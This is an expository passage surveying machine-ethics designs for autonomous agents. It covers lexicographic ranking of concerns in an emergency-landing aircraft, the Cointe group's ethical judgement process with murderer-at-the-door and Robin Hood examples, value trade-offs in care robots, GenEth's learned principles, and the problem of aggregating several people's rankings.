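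The risk grows when designers move rankings from one system to another, because BDI researchers have not agreed on whether the highest or lowest number comes first. *Tractable reasoning about Agent Programming in Dynamic Preference Logic* (Souza, Moreira and Vieira, 2019) also ranks an agent's desires and compares possible states of the world level by level, but it begins with the lowest number. A state satisfies a level only if it satisfies every desire at that level, so missing one desire is as bad as missing all of them. Under this rule, an aircraft that had to break one Rule of the Air would have no reason, at that level, to avoid breaking the other, whereas Ethan's counting within a level gives it one.

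### Whether lesser harms should ever add up

The main moral objection to Ethan's order is that it lets no amount of lesser harm outweigh a graver one. Suppose the road is closed and the aircraft must choose between the two fields. One contains a single walker, who would probably have time to move aside, and the power lines over the other supply a hospital. The agent accepts damage to the lines, and would do so even if they supplied a whole city, because hitting people has rank 5 and damaging critical infrastructure has rank 4.

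Dennis presents the order as a way to implement what W. D. Ross called prima facie duties, which hold unless a weightier duty conflicts with them. Ross thought that people had to judge in each case which duty was weightier. An Ethan agent doesn't make this judgement within a context, because the designer has already made it for every case.

The Ethan agent counts the entries on its list that a plan violates, not the people who suffer, so a million headaches would count as one violation. The familiar philosophical version of the objection, which weighs a million headaches against one death, therefore hardly arises. But the same counting leads to a more serious objection, because the marks don't record the degree of a violation. If there were one walker in one field and a hundred people in another, and the planner marked the fields identically, the agent would consider landing in either equally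 ethical. Most people would think this is wrong, even if they disagree about whether a power cut can outweigh a death.

A designer can reduce the problem by splitting a concern. "Collide with one person" might have rank 5 and "collide with several people" rank 6. But someone then has to decide how many people count as several, and whether a near-certain collision with one person is better than a remote chance of hitting three. Even ignoring probability, each split requires a judgement about amounts, which the ranking was supposed to make unnecessary.

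A strict ranking can still take degree into account. Dennis and Fisher describe a robot that tries to intercept a person who is walking towards a dangerous object. The robot's test code of ethics is Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which put preventing harm to humans first, obedience second and the robot's own survival third. Under the first law, the robot prefers the interception point that keeps the person further from danger. A lower law decides only when the options are equal under the higher ones.

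However, measurement makes a strict order more rigid. If the robot compares distances exactly, two points will almost never tie, so the lower laws will almost never matter. The robot would let itself be destroyed to keep the person one centimetre further from danger. Ethan's yes-or-no marks are crude, but they produce many ties, which let the lesser concerns affect the choice.

A designer might tell the robot to treat small differences as ties, but this can make its preferences circular. Suppose points A, B and C keep the person 1.0, 1.4 and 1.8 metres from danger, and differences under half a metre count as ties. Suppose also that A is safest for the robot and C least safe. The robot prefers A to B because the distances tie and A is safer for it, and it prefers B to C for the same reason. But it prefers C to A because their distances differ by 0.8 metres, which is too much to count as a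 tie. Sorting distances into fixed bands would prevent this, but a difference of a centimetre could then decide the matter if it put two points in different bands.

### The case for a strict order

The best argument for Ethan's order is that it requires less agreement among the people who write and approve it. They have to agree that hitting a person is worse than hitting a power line, but not how many times worse. If the designer changed the rank of hitting people from 5 to 9 and left the other ranks alone, Ethan's choices would stay the same. If the ranks were simply added, the total for the field with people would rise from 7 to 11, making it a worse choice than the field with power lines. Addition therefore depends on the sizes of the gaps between ranks, which people are much less likely to know or agree on.

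The agent's choice is also easy to predict. Given the list and the marks on each plan, a person can work out by hand what the agent will do. The smart home that failed to evacuate people in a fire shows why predictability matters and that readable rules don't guarantee it. To foresee that failure, a reader had to trace a chain of causes and apply the doctrine of double effect to every link. With Ethan, a reader compares two short lists. The planner makes the harder predictions about what a manoeuvre might hit, and checking the ranking alone doesn't verify those.

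A clear order also gives a verifier a clear property to test: whenever the agent violates a concern, its other untried plans were no better. *Formal Raising* (2026), which proposes ethical verification throughout an AI system's development, cites the work of Dennis and colleagues as showing that formal methods can establish this kind of property. But rules that don't use a strict order can also be verified. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) applies fuzzy logic, in which statements can be true to a degree, to ethical decisions based on risk. It represents the decision models as Petri nets, a mathematical notation for processes, so that their designers can verify them formally. Ease of verification is therefore a stronger reason to use a precise rule than to use a strict order in particular.

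The defence seems most convincing for the emergencies Ethan was built for, where there are few options, the outcomes differ in kind, and a regulator wants to know in advance what the aircraft will sacrifice. The defence is weaker for an agent's everyday decisions, where most harms and benefits differ in amount rather than kind.

### Letting values trade off

In *No Pizza for You* (2017), Cranefield, Winikoff and colleagues consider an everyday decision about which meal a care robot should provide for an elderly person. Four values bear on the choice: the person's desires, health, wealth and concern for sustainability. The robot can serve toast or a frozen meal, or fetch a pizza from a local company or from a cheaper but less sustainable multinational.

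Each value has a target and a current level, which falls over time if the robot does nothing to promote it. The designer annotates plans with the amount by which they raise or lower each level. The robot then looks for the course of action with the lowest total cost:

```
cost = sum over all values of  salience × (shortfall)²
shortfall = target − level after acting, or 0 if the level is above the target
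```

Salience measures how much a value matters to the current goal. Squaring a shortfall makes one large shortfall count more than several small ones with the same total, so a shortfall of 20 counts as 400, while two shortfalls of 10 count as 200 together.

In one of the paper's examples, all four targets are 100 and all four values are equally salient. The starting levels are 110 for desire, 50 for health, 80 for wealth and 20 for sustainability. Applying the formula to the printed effects of each meal gives these costs:

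| Meal | Desire | Health | Wealth | Sustainability | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen meal | +10 | +10 | −7 | +15 | 6,554 |
| Toast | +5 | −10 | −1 | +20 | 7,641 |
| Local pizza | +20 | −3 | −20 | +8.5 | 9,521 |
| Multinational pizza | +20 | −5 | −10 | −5 | 11,150 |

The figures for local pizza are averages because the robot walks to the shop in good weather, which has a probability of one half, and drives otherwise.

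Cranefield and colleagues report that their solver chose the local pizza in this situation, but their formula and figures favour the frozen meal, which does better on health, wealth and sustainability. The pizza does better only on desire, which is already above its target, so increasing it further brings no benefit under the formula, and no choice of salience could rank the pizza above the frozen meal. The researchers presumably ran slightly different figures from those in the paper. Ethan's reversed listing is just as wrong, but readers can spot that error as soon as they notice a manned aircraft ranked below a runway light, whereas they have to do the arithmetic to find this one.

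The method can express things that a fixed order cannot. If the robot has neglected the person's health for a week, health becomes more pressing, whereas an Ethan concern keeps its rank in a given context regardless of past events. Cranefield and colleagues give the example of someone who is trying to lose weight but eats cake on a birthday. Enjoyment takes priority over health in the choice of food, but health can still be a reason to walk to the shop. Their solver can find such combinations because it searches all the connected choices together, from the meal to the means of transport. It solved this example, which had 194 variables and 370 constraints, in about a quarter of a second.

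This flexibility is reasonable for a value like healthy eating, where a good month can justify a pizza, but it would be alarming if the value were other people's safety. Levels above the target carry no penalty, so an agent with a long record of careful behaviour could injure someone without being penalised, as long as its safety level stayed above the target. A designer could avoid this by ranking serious harms in a strict order and letting values trade off only between plans that tie on that ranking.

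Visser, Thangarajah and Harland (2011), in *Reasoning About Preferences in BDI Agent Systems*, aim more modestly to let a user influence how an agent achieves a goal. In their example, a travel agent program, a user who prefers flying to taking the train gives planes a score of 0 and trains 100, with lower scores better. The program uses such preferences to score each plan, then tries the plans from most to least preferred until one succeeds. Like Ethan's concerns, the preferences are soft. A preference for a particular airline affects only the order in which the program tries plans, whereas a goal of flying with that airline would force the program to treat every other way of travelling as a failure.

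Dennis and colleagues cite earlier work by Sebastian Sardiña and Steven Shapiro, whose agents rank goals and select plans in much the same way as their own. They do not claim that their method of ordering plans is new, but say that, as far as they know, nobody had applied this kind of planning to ethics.

When an agent ranks ethical principles, the person affected by a low ranking may not be the one who chose the order. If the travel program can't book a flight and books a train, the person who stated the preference takes the train. But the member of staff beside the runway, who could be hurt by the aircraft's choice, did not write its list.

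Visser and colleagues also let preferences affect the sequence of an agent's tasks. If a user wants to fly with a certain airline only when the accommodation is a hotel, the program tries to book the accommodation before the flight to determine whether the preference applies. Ethan's order, by contrast, compares plans by the marks they already have, so it gives the agent no reason to take a harmless step first to find out which concerns are at stake.

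## Ranking ethical principles and judging actions

In the ethical judgement process, the agent ranks pass-or-fail principles instead of harms. Cointe and colleagues give the agent several principles because a single one sometimes fails to settle a choice. They call this a dilemma, and the agent can use its other principles to break the tie.

Boissier and colleagues observe that people rarely rely on one principle. They cite the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who argues that people combine parts of several principles to defend a view they already hold. An agent that ranks its principles in a fixed order can't do this, because the ranking is set before the agent reaches a verdict, but its designer can still choose and rank the principles to support a view the designer already holds.

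### From a situation to a rightful action

The process has five steps.

1. The agent assesses the situation, turning what it perceives into beliefs and desires.
2. It finds the desirable actions and, separately, the feasible ones. An action is feasible if the agent's beliefs satisfy its conditions. It is desirable if the agent wants to perform it or wants one of its consequences.
3. It finds the moral actions, using its value supports and moral rules.
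4. It applies every principle to every action, which produces a table of passes and fails.
5. It uses the ranking to select the rightful actions from the table. Its ordinary deliberation then turns a rightful action into an intention.

The sets from steps 2 and 3 need not overlap. In their 2017 article, Cointe and colleagues point out that saving the world is moral even for an agent that neither wants to do it nor can. They also suggest that an agent could want an action only because it makes another one possible.

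Cointe and colleagues deliberately keep desires and morals apart until step 4. In a rival design by Battaglino, Damiano and Lesmo, values produce emotions, and the agent plans around the emotions it expects to have. Cointe and colleagues object that such an agent can't distinguish what it wants from what it thinks is right, so it can't explain how it reconciled the two.

The 2016 paper describes the agent in step 4 as evaluating all "desirable, feasible and moral" actions, which could mean only actions that are all three. The agent would then exclude a good deed it had no desire to do before applying any principle to it. The 2017 article uses "or" instead of "and", and the worked examples fit the "or" reading.

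### The murderer at the door

In the 1790s, the writer Benjamin Constant objected to Immanuel Kant that if lying is always wrong, nobody may lie even to a murderer who asks where a friend is hiding. Cointe and colleagues adapt this case to show how the last two steps work. In their version, the murderer threatens to kill the friend's host unless the host cooperates. The host has two moral rules, to prevent murders and not to lie, and wants to avoid trouble with the murderer. The host can tell the truth, lie or refuse to answer.

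The host has three principles. In order of preference, they are to satisfy the doctrine of double effect, to avoid anything a moral rule forbids, and to do anything possible that at least one rule or desire supports. The 2016 paper gives these results, with the most preferred principle on the left:

| Action | Double effect | No rule forbids it | A rule or desire supports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | pass | fail | pass |
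| Lie | fail | fail | pass |
| Refuse to answer | pass | pass | pass |

The doctrine of double effect permits an action that has a bad effect if it meets four conditions:

1. The action is good in itself, or at least indifferent.
2. The agent intends the good effect and not the bad one, and can't achieve the good effect without the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means of producing the good one.
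4. There is a proportionately grave reason for allowing the bad effect.

The paper doesn't explain the entries in this column. Lying presumably fails the first condition, because it breaks the host's own rules. Refusing seems to pass, since silence is at worst morally neutral. Telling the truth is harder to defend. The host doesn't want the friend to die, but the murderer spares the host only because he has got what he came for. A strict reader could say that the friend's death is the means to the host's safety, which would breach the third condition. A more lenient reader would say that the answer is the means and the death is a further effect.

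In the printed results, telling the truth and refusing both satisfy the top principle, so the agent moves to the next principle. Only refusing satisfies that one, so refusing is the rightful action. Cointe and colleagues note that without this tie-break, the two actions would be equally right.

But the ranking doesn't affect the outcome in this example, because refusing passes all three tests and would be chosen under any ranking. Lying could never be chosen, since telling the truth passes every test that lying passes and one more. If the host could not refuse, the process would therefore have the host give the friend away, whatever the order of the principles. Constant thought no sane morality could accept this conclusion. To avoid it, the designer would have to change the moral rules, for instance by making it acceptable to lie to a murderer.

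The verdict also depends on whose murder the host has to prevent. If refusing gets the host killed, refusing arguably breaks the rule about preventing murders. It would then fail the middle test and tie with telling the truth in every column.

The 2017 article removes this ambiguity. The rule now forbids endangering *other* people, and the host knows that refusing means dying in the friend's place. Cointe and colleagues also drop the doctrine of double effect and reverse the order of the two remaining principles:

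| Action | A rule or desire supports it | No rule forbids it |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | pass | fail |
| Lie | pass | fail |
| Refuse to answer | pass | pass |

All three actions pass the preferred principle, so only the tie-break selects refusing. The article warns that without the tie-break the host would face a dilemma between telling the truth and refusing, but by its own table lying would also be in the tie. The warning fits the 2016 results and was probably carried over from that version. Lying does rank better in the new table than in the old one. If refusing were impossible, lying and telling the truth would now tie, and the agent would have no ethical reason to betray the friend.

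*Coopération entre agents autonomes fondée sur l’éthique* (Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier, 2017), in its talk slides, gives a third version of the principles. One principle now requires an action to have the support of both a moral rule and a desire, where the 2016 paper accepts either. In the 2016 example, only telling the truth has both. With this change, the order of the principles decides whether the friend lives, because the host still refuses to answer if this principle is ranked last, as in the slides, but tells the murderer where to look if it is ranked first.

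### Robin Hood's six principles

The 2016 paper's larger example is written in answer set programming, in which the programmer states rules and a solver finds the conclusions that satisfy them. The program skips situation assessment and starts from a list of beliefs. The agent, Robin Hood, believes that Paul is the only poor person, that Marian is unmarried and that he himself is not poor. He wants to court Marian and to steal from anyone rich. He has no desire to give Paul money, though doing so would be good under his moral rules.

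Robin has six principles, in this order. Each requires the action to be possible.

| Order | Principle | What else the action must be |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | perfAct | desired, not undesired, moral, not immoral |
| 2 | dutNR | moral, not immoral, not undesired |
| 3 | desNR | desired, not undesired, not immoral |
| 4 | dutFst | moral, not immoral |
| 5 | nR | not immoral, not undesired |
| 6 | desFst | desired |

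"Undesired" here means that the agent has a desire against the action, which is different from merely not wanting it. "NR" appears to stand for "no regrets". Boissier and colleagues explain that Robin prefers a perfect act, then an act he will not regret on either moral or personal grounds, then one that merely satisfies morality. Their description of desFst is looser than the one above and would accept any action that is not undesired. The printed results fit the stricter version, because only the actions Robin wants satisfy desFst.

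The program evaluates eleven actions, but they fall into three groups with identical results:

| Actions | perfAct | dutNR | desNR | dutFst | nR | desFst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give to Paul | fail | pass | fail | pass | pass | fail |
| Court Marian, steal from Prince John, steal from Peter | fail | fail | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Wait, give to any of four other people, steal from Little John, steal from Marian | fail | fail | fail | fail | pass | fail |

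No action passes perfAct, because nothing Robin wants is also moral. Giving to Paul is the only action that passes dutNR, so it is the rightful action. Unlike in the murderer case, the order of the principles matters here. If Robin ranked desNR above dutNR, he would court Marian or rob somebody instead of giving to Paul.

A change in Robin's desires could have the same effect. In this program, any gift makes the giver poor, so if Robin would rather not be poor, giving to Paul is undesired. It then fails dutNR and passes only dutFst, which ranks below desNR, and courting Marian and robbing the rich become the rightful actions. Robin's order therefore lets a mild reluctance override a duty, which isn't obvious from reading it. A designer who didn't want this would have to move dutFst up the list.

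If Robin were unable to give to Paul, he would have three rightful actions: courting Marian, robbing Prince John and robbing Peter. All three have the same result on every principle, so no ranking of the principles could separate them. Robin's rules don't treat robbing the rich as immoral, and nothing else in the process distinguishes a courtship from a robbery.

Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues (2018), in *Building ethical collectives*, work through a smaller version in which Robin does want to give to the poor. He must choose between giving to a peasant and courting Marian, and his only principle is that an action is right if and only if it is possible, desired and moral. Giving meets this test, but courting doesn't because it isn't moral under any rule. They add that courting would become ethical if giving were impossible. This can't follow from the principle as stated, since courting would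 still not be moral. It would follow if Robin had a second, less demanding principle to fall back on, such as desNR. Ranking several principles is useful because a single absolute one can leave an agent with no right action.

### Testing the printed judgement rules

The prose in these papers describes a lexicographic comparison. Written out in full, it comes to this:

```
Action Y beats action X if there is a principle P such that
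   Y passes P and X fails P, and
   Y and X have the same result on every principle ranked above P.
An action is rightful if no available action beats it.
```

This has the same form as the comparison of counts in Ethan, but with passes and fails instead of numbers of violations. The programs printed in the papers do something different, which readers can confirm by applying them to the examples by hand.

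The 2016 rule, which Boissier and colleagues reprint in their project report, amounts to this:

```
X is rightful if X passes some principle P, and
   no available action passes a principle ranked above P.
```

In effect, the program goes down the list until it reaches a principle that some action passes, and returns every action that passes it. It does not check the principles below that one, so it omits the tie-break described in the text. This makes no difference for Robin Hood, because only one action passes dutNR. For the host, the program would return both telling the truth and refusing.

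The 2017 rule adds a condition:

```
X is rightful if X passes some principle P, and
   no available action passes a principle ranked above P and also fails P.
```

The addition makes the rule more permissive. Suppose one of two actions passes both of two principles, while the other passes only the lower one. The first action should win. But the rule excludes the second only if some action passes the higher principle and *fails* the lower one. Because the first action also passes the lower principle, it does not exclude the second, and the rule returns both.

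| Case | Comparison described in the text | 2016 rule | 2017 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murderer, 2016 results | refuse | tell the truth, refuse | all three actions |
| Murderer, 2017 results | refuse | all three actions | all three actions |
| Robin Hood | give to Paul | give to Paul | all eleven actions |
| Action A passes both principles, B only the lower | A | A | A and B |

Under the 2017 rule, all eleven of Robin's actions are rightful because they all pass nR. No action can pass a higher principle and fail nR, so the rule does not exclude waiting or stealing from Marian.

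The most likely explanation is a mistake in the last condition. If the rule tested whether X fails the higher principle, it would return the same actions as the 2016 rule, though still without a tie-break. Both programs also label each rightful action with the principle it passed. The full software could use these labels to keep only the actions that passed the highest principle. This would correct the last two rows of the table but not the first two, where the actions that should be rejected also pass the highest principle.

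The mismatch may be more than a programming error, because the group describes two different uses for a ranking. In *Multi-Agent Based Ethical Asset Management*, Cointe and colleagues describe an agent that follows its preferred principle and turns to the next one if it can't. The 2016 program implements this fallback order correctly. In the lexicographic version, lower principles also break ties between actions that are equal on the higher ones. In the introduction to the 2018 report, the agent follows its most preferred principle, but in a later chapter it compares all its principles in lexicographic order.

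The lexicographic version seems better, since an agent that has already computed the whole table has no reason to ignore most of it. But it needs a total order of the principles. The 2016 paper allows a partial order, in which the designer can leave some principles unranked against each other. If one action satisfies only the first of two unranked principles and another satisfies only the second, the comparison gives no answer. The 2017 article avoids this by requiring a total order, but the designer must then rank every pair of principles.

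### A simulated share market

In their 2017 article, Cointe and colleagues also tested the process as a way of making decisions, in a simulated market for shares in four French companies. The market had 50 traders that placed random orders to keep prices moving, 10 speculators without ethics and 10 ethical agents. Each started with a random portfolio worth about €500. They ran the simulation ten times, for 30 minutes each. An earlier version had only two ethical agents and eight speculators, partly because it had to run on a laptop.

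The speculators and the ethical agents want the same trades. Both compare a share's average price over a short and a long period. If the short-period average is higher, they assume the price is rising and want to buy. Otherwise they want to sell. They do the opposite when the price moves more than two standard deviations from its recent average, which they take as a sign that the trend is about to reverse. The ethical agents then put these desires through the judgement process, while the speculators act on them directly.

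The ethical agents' moral knowledge concerns two of the companies. Legrand, which makes electrical equipment, has a label from the Forest Stewardship Council, and the agents class trading its shares as moral. They class trading in EDF, the nuclear producer, as both moral and immoral. They have no moral views about AB Science or Accor. Over the ten runs, they made these trades:

| Company | Purchases | Sales | Percentage of all trades |
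|---|---|---|---|
| AB Science | 6,242 | 5,928 | 23 |
| Accor | 7,665 | 7,349 | 29 |
| EDF | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Legrand | 12,948 | 12,284 | 48 |

The article gives Legrand's share as 49%, but its counts come to 48%. The counts must cover only the ethical agents, since the random traders dealt in all four companies.

All the agents' principles rule out immoral actions, so the absence of EDF trades confirms only that the software runs as intended. Legrand's share is more informative. An even split among the three companies the agents were willing to trade in would have given each a third, so a few lines of moral knowledge apparently moved a good deal of trading towards Legrand. The size of this effect is uncertain because the article doesn't report how the speculators divided their trades. If Legrand's price happened to give more signals to trade, the speculators would have favoured it too.

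It is also unclear why more than half the trades were in companies with no moral significance. Cointe and colleagues explain that the agents turned to these when no more ethical investment was possible, and an agent may well have run out of cash or of Legrand shares to sell. But the printed judgement rule could produce the same pattern, and the trade counts aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. A desired trade in Legrand satisfies both perfectAct, which requires a moral action, and desireNR, which requires only one that isn't immoral. A desired trade in Accor satisfies only desireNR. In this case the 2017 rule returns both actions, so an agent could have judged the Accor trade rightful even when a Legrand trade was available. The Aristotelian principle that the agents rank above these two might exclude Accor, but the article doesn't print that principle's code.

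The agents' conduct would also puzzle most ethical investors. They sold Legrand shares almost as often as they bought them, and gained the same moral approval for both. An investor who wanted to support a company would presumably buy its shares and keep them. An ethical agent that started with EDF shares held them to the end, because selling them was as immoral as buying them. The judgment process applies only to actions, and keeping a share is not an action in this model, so a green investor can own part of a nuclear company indefinitely without breaching any principle.

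All the ethical agents shared one set of rules and one order of principles, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of that order. Cointe and colleagues propose trying other principles and comparing the judgements. In the earlier paper, they also leave open what ethical trading would cost an investor who used a serious trading strategy, and how a large number of ethical agents would affect the market.

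### Degrees, options and desires

The model has no degrees of desire, ability or rightfulness, which limits the principles a designer can write. *Multi-Agent Based Ethical Asset Management* gives the example principle that it is right to do the most desirable action that is at least amoral. But step 2 of the process only sorts actions into those the agent desires and those it doesn't, so "most desirable" has no meaning unless the designer adds a scale. Principles that weigh consequences have the same problem, because an agent could test whether an action has a bad result but not whether that result is worse than another action's.

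Unlike the doctrine of double effect, none of Robin's principles depends on causation, and the 2017 murderer example drops the doctrine. Cointe and colleagues suggest adding causal reasoning to the model and cite work by Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia that does this. The 2018 project report still describes the principles as abstract functions that somebody has to fill in. So far, the group has mostly demonstrated a way of ranking moral theories, using rough approximations of the theories.

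Whether an action is rightful also depends on what else the agent could do. Cointe and colleagues intend this, since in their view an agent can use a theory of the good to judge an action moral or immoral by itself, but can use a theory of the right only to judge it against the alternatives. If the starving orphan can get the apple honestly, stealing it is no longer right, though it is no more immoral than before. This matches how most people think about necessity, but it gives whoever draws up the list of actions a large influence on the verdict. An orphan whose program had no action for asking the shopkeeper would steal the apple and be able to justify it. To check the decision, an investigator would need the list of actions as well as the principles.

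The designer can also rank desire above everything else. Cointe and colleagues count an agent with no moral rules, whose only principle is to do what it desires, as an ethical agent in their sense. They call it hedonic and distinguish it from the speculators, even though the two could make identical trades, because it goes through the whole process and explicitly treats its actions as neither moral nor immoral. This breadth is useful for representing any ethics an agent might encounter, including bad ones. But an action judged "rightful" is not necessarily decent, and a buyer who knew only that an agent used the ethical judgement process would know very little about how it would behave.

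Robin's own order guards against this as long as he can wait. Every principle except desFst rules out immoral actions, and desFst comes last. Waiting is neither immoral nor undesired, so it passes nR and beats any immoral action, however much Robin wants to perform it. If desFst came first, this protection would disappear. If Robin also adopted Friar Tuck's rule from the 2018 report, under which all stealing is immoral, he would court Marian when he could and otherwise rob Prince John, even with Paul there to help. The original order protects people only while some harmless action is available, and the aircraft without brakes has none.

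## Where the ranking comes from and when it should change

Programmers set the order of Robin Hood's principles and the ranks in Ethan's lists. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that their aircraft autonomously chooses its actions but not its concerns or policy, which somebody constructs outside the agent. That person could consult experts, adopt a professional code or ask the people the agent will affect. A program could also work out a principle from cases that people have already judged.

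### Who could supply an order

Experts know which outcomes are possible, but not necessarily which are worse. A pilot can tell a designer that an aircraft without brakes may hit the runway lights, but knowing how to fly doesn't settle whether a power cut matters more than one person's injury. *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (2025), a paper on robots with ranked objectives, acknowledges that such priorities often come from experts' subjective input. The main advantage of using a single expert or a small team is that they can produce a complete order and take responsibility for it.

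A professional code has more authority, because a profession has debated and adopted it, but most codes list duties without ranking them. American engineers must hold the public's safety "paramount", which puts that duty first but leaves most of the others unranked. The Canadian Psychological Association ranks its four principles, from respect for people's dignity down to responsibility to society. But it says other principles may override the first when somebody is in clear and imminent danger of bodily harm, so even this order changes with the situation.

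The people affected seem to have the strongest claim to a say in the ranking, but a designer may not know who they are. For example, nobody could have consulted the member of staff beside the runway about that emergency. Dennis (2023), in *Verifiable Machine Ethics*, lists how to identify stakeholders as an open question for the field. Dennis and colleagues also ask who gets left out of such consultations and when society's values should override a user's. Dennis and Fisher use the smart home that failed to evacuate its occupants to argue that consultation doesn't guarantee good behaviour.

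All three methods ask people for a general ranking of principles, which many find hard to give. It is easier to say whether a robot should call a nurse when a patient refuses a particular pill than to say whether health outranks autonomy.

### Learning a principle from judged cases

The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson start from judgements of this kind. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) describes a program that questions ethicists about particular dilemmas and generalises from their answers. The Andersons argue that ethicists agree about many cases, especially about how machines should treat people, and that machines should not make decisions where ethicists genuinely disagree.

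One of their examples is whether a car should take control from its driver. Each action gets a score on every duty, positive if it satisfies the duty and negative if it violates it. GenEth then subtracts the worse action's scores from the better one's. Two of the cases look like this:

| Case | Better action | Preventing collisions | Staying in lane | Respecting the driver's autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
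| Driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object | leave the driver in control | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Driver weaves in and out of the lane on an empty road | take control | 0 | 2 | −2 |

The program begins with a principle that accepts everything: one action is preferable to another if each difference is at least −2, the lowest value possible. It raises these minimums until the principle rejects the mirror image of each case, in which the worse action would count as better. After the first case, the principle requires only that the difference in autonomy be at least −1. The second case doesn't fit, because taking control costs two points of autonomy, so GenEth tightens the first clause and adds another:

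```
staying in lane ≥ −1 and autonomy ≥ −1
or
staying in lane ≥ 1
```

After six cases, the principle has five clauses. Under one, an action is preferable if it does at least one point better at staying in lane. Under another, an action is preferable if it does at least one point better at preventing collisions. If taking control would prevent a collision but carry the car out of its lane, taking control is preferable under the collision clause and leaving the driver in control is preferable under the lane clause. The principle fits all six cases but does not settle this very common choice in driving. Anderson and Anderson expect further cases to refine it.

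To test GenEth's principles, five ethicists each answered 28 questions across four domains. They agreed with the system on 123 of the 140 answers, and a majority agreed with it on every question. However, 60% of the questions came from the training cases, and one of the ethicists worked on the project and agreed every time. The other four agreed on 95 of 112 answers, or about 85%, which is still a fairly good result for so few training cases.

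### The value-driven agent

*Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (Liao, Anderson and Anderson, 2018) describes a care robot that acts on a learned principle. The robot has ten yes-or-no perceptions, such as whether its battery is low or the patient has refused medication. A decision tree, which the program derives from an ethicist's examples, uses these perceptions to score each of six actions on seven duties. The robot then ranks the actions using the principle's ten clauses and performs the top one.

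Suppose the robot is fully charged and the patient, after a reminder, has refused medication. The robot could warn the patient that it will notify an overseer, or it could go and charge its battery. One clause of the principle applies as follows:

| Duty | Warn | Charge | Difference | Minimum in the clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honour commitments | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Maintain readiness | 0 | 1 | −1 | −4 |
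| Minimise harm to the patient | 1 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| Maximise good to the patient | −1 | −1 | 0 | −2 |
| Minimise non-interaction | 0 | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| Respect autonomy | −1 | 0 | −1 | −4 |
| Prevent persistent immobility | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every difference meets its minimum, so warning is preferable to charging. A minimum of −4 imposes no restriction, since no difference can be lower. Under this clause, one action is preferable to another if it is at least one point better at avoiding harm, no worse at preventing immobility, at most one point worse at honouring commitments and at most two points worse for the patient's good. Charging is not preferable to warning under any of the ten clauses.

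The robot therefore has no fixed order of duties. Liao and colleagues doubt that values form the total order that some other systems assume, because one action can satisfy several duties and violate others, all to different degrees. Anderson and Anderson report an earlier proof that simple weights cannot capture the relationships between duties.

This flexibility allows contradictions that can't arise with a list of ranks. When the battery is low, charging scores three points better on readiness than going back to wait for a task, and two points worse on the patient's good. Under one clause, charging is preferable if it gains at least three points of readiness and loses no more than two of good. Under another, waiting is preferable if it gains at least one point of good and loses no more than three of readiness. Both clauses apply here, and Liao and colleagues treat a pair like this as one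 in which neither action is ethically preferable. The conflict doesn't matter in their example, because warning the patient is preferable to both, but a robot left with only these two options would have no ethical reason to recharge. The cause may be a bound that is off by one, which someone would notice only by comparing the clauses.

### Asking the user, one dilemma at a time

Ethicists may agree about medication reminders, but households should decide for themselves how to choose between comfort and cost. In *Learning behaviours aligned with moral values in a multi-agent system* (Chaput, 2022), agents learn such preferences from the people they represent. Each agent manages a building's electricity in a simulated grid, taking into account the occupants' comfort, affordability, fair access for everyone and environmental sustainability. The agents learn by trial and error, and separate judging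 agents each reward their actions according to one of these values.

In a first phase, an agent tries out actions and learns how well each one serves each value. It doesn't ask the user anything yet, because its early estimates are unreliable and a choice based on them would soon be out of date.

In the second phase, the agent acts for a user, who has set a threshold for each value. If the threshold for affordability is 80%, an action is acceptable only if its learned affordability score is at least 80% of the best possible score. The agent discards any action if another scores at least as well on every value and better on at least one. If any remaining actions meet all the thresholds, the agent performs the one with the highest total score without asking the user. If none do, the agent has a dilemma and shows the user the options.

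Chaput had to keep the agent from interrupting the user too often. In an early version, the agent itself decided which dilemmas were alike. Over 10,000 steps it distinguished 1,826 kinds, more than half of which occurred only once, so it would still have asked too often. In the final design, the user marks the boundaries of a context when settling a dilemma, such as a range of hours or comfort levels. The agent then repeats the chosen action whenever a later dilemma falls within those boundaries. It also removes options with nearly the same effect, which cuts the choice from as many as 20 actions to about 4 to 6.

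The agent stores the action the user chose, not a ranking. If a user accepts a cold house on winter evenings to save money, the agent doesn't infer that affordability outranks comfort. That seems prudent, because a single choice can depend heavily on its circumstances, but the agent must then ask again in every new context. The user also never sees the trade-offs the agent makes among acceptable actions, where it just adds up the scores.

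Chaput asks whether users should be able to make their agents ignore a value altogether. If a user set the threshold for fair access to zero, the agent would never treat unfairness to the neighbours as a reason to stop and ask, and the neighbours have no say in the setting. A ranking that affects several people arguably has to draw on more than one person's preferences. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies whole societies.

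### Combining several people's rankings

Suppose a care robot needs a single ranking of three principles: respect the resident's autonomy, protect their health and protect their privacy. The resident, a daughter and a nurse each rank the principles.

| Person | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident | autonomy | privacy | health |
| Daughter | health | autonomy | privacy |
| Nurse | privacy | health | autonomy |

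The obvious method, comparing the principles in pairs and following the majority, gives the robot no top principle to apply first. The resident and the daughter put autonomy above privacy, the resident and the nurse put privacy above health, and the daughter and the nurse put health above autonomy. The majority's preferences therefore form a cycle, although each person's own ranking is consistent.

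Voting in rounds only hides the problem, because whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the result. If the group first votes between autonomy and privacy and then between the winner and health, health wins. If it starts with privacy and health, autonomy wins, and if it starts with health and autonomy, privacy wins.

Learning from cases doesn't avoid the circle either if the cases record majority verdicts. If GenEth receives three actions that each serve one of these principles, along with the majority's preference between each pair, it can find clauses that fit all three verdicts. The robot could not then sort the actions from best to worst, because each one loses to another. Anderson and Anderson avoid this by using only cases that ethicists agree on, which leaves out contested cases.

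Circles of this kind need not be common. With three people and three principles, one occurs only if each principle comes first for one person, second for another and third for the other. That is true of 12 of the 216 combinations of rankings, or about 6%. Circles may be rarer in real groups, since people who work together tend to share some priorities, or more common if somebody has picked the members to represent opposing interests.

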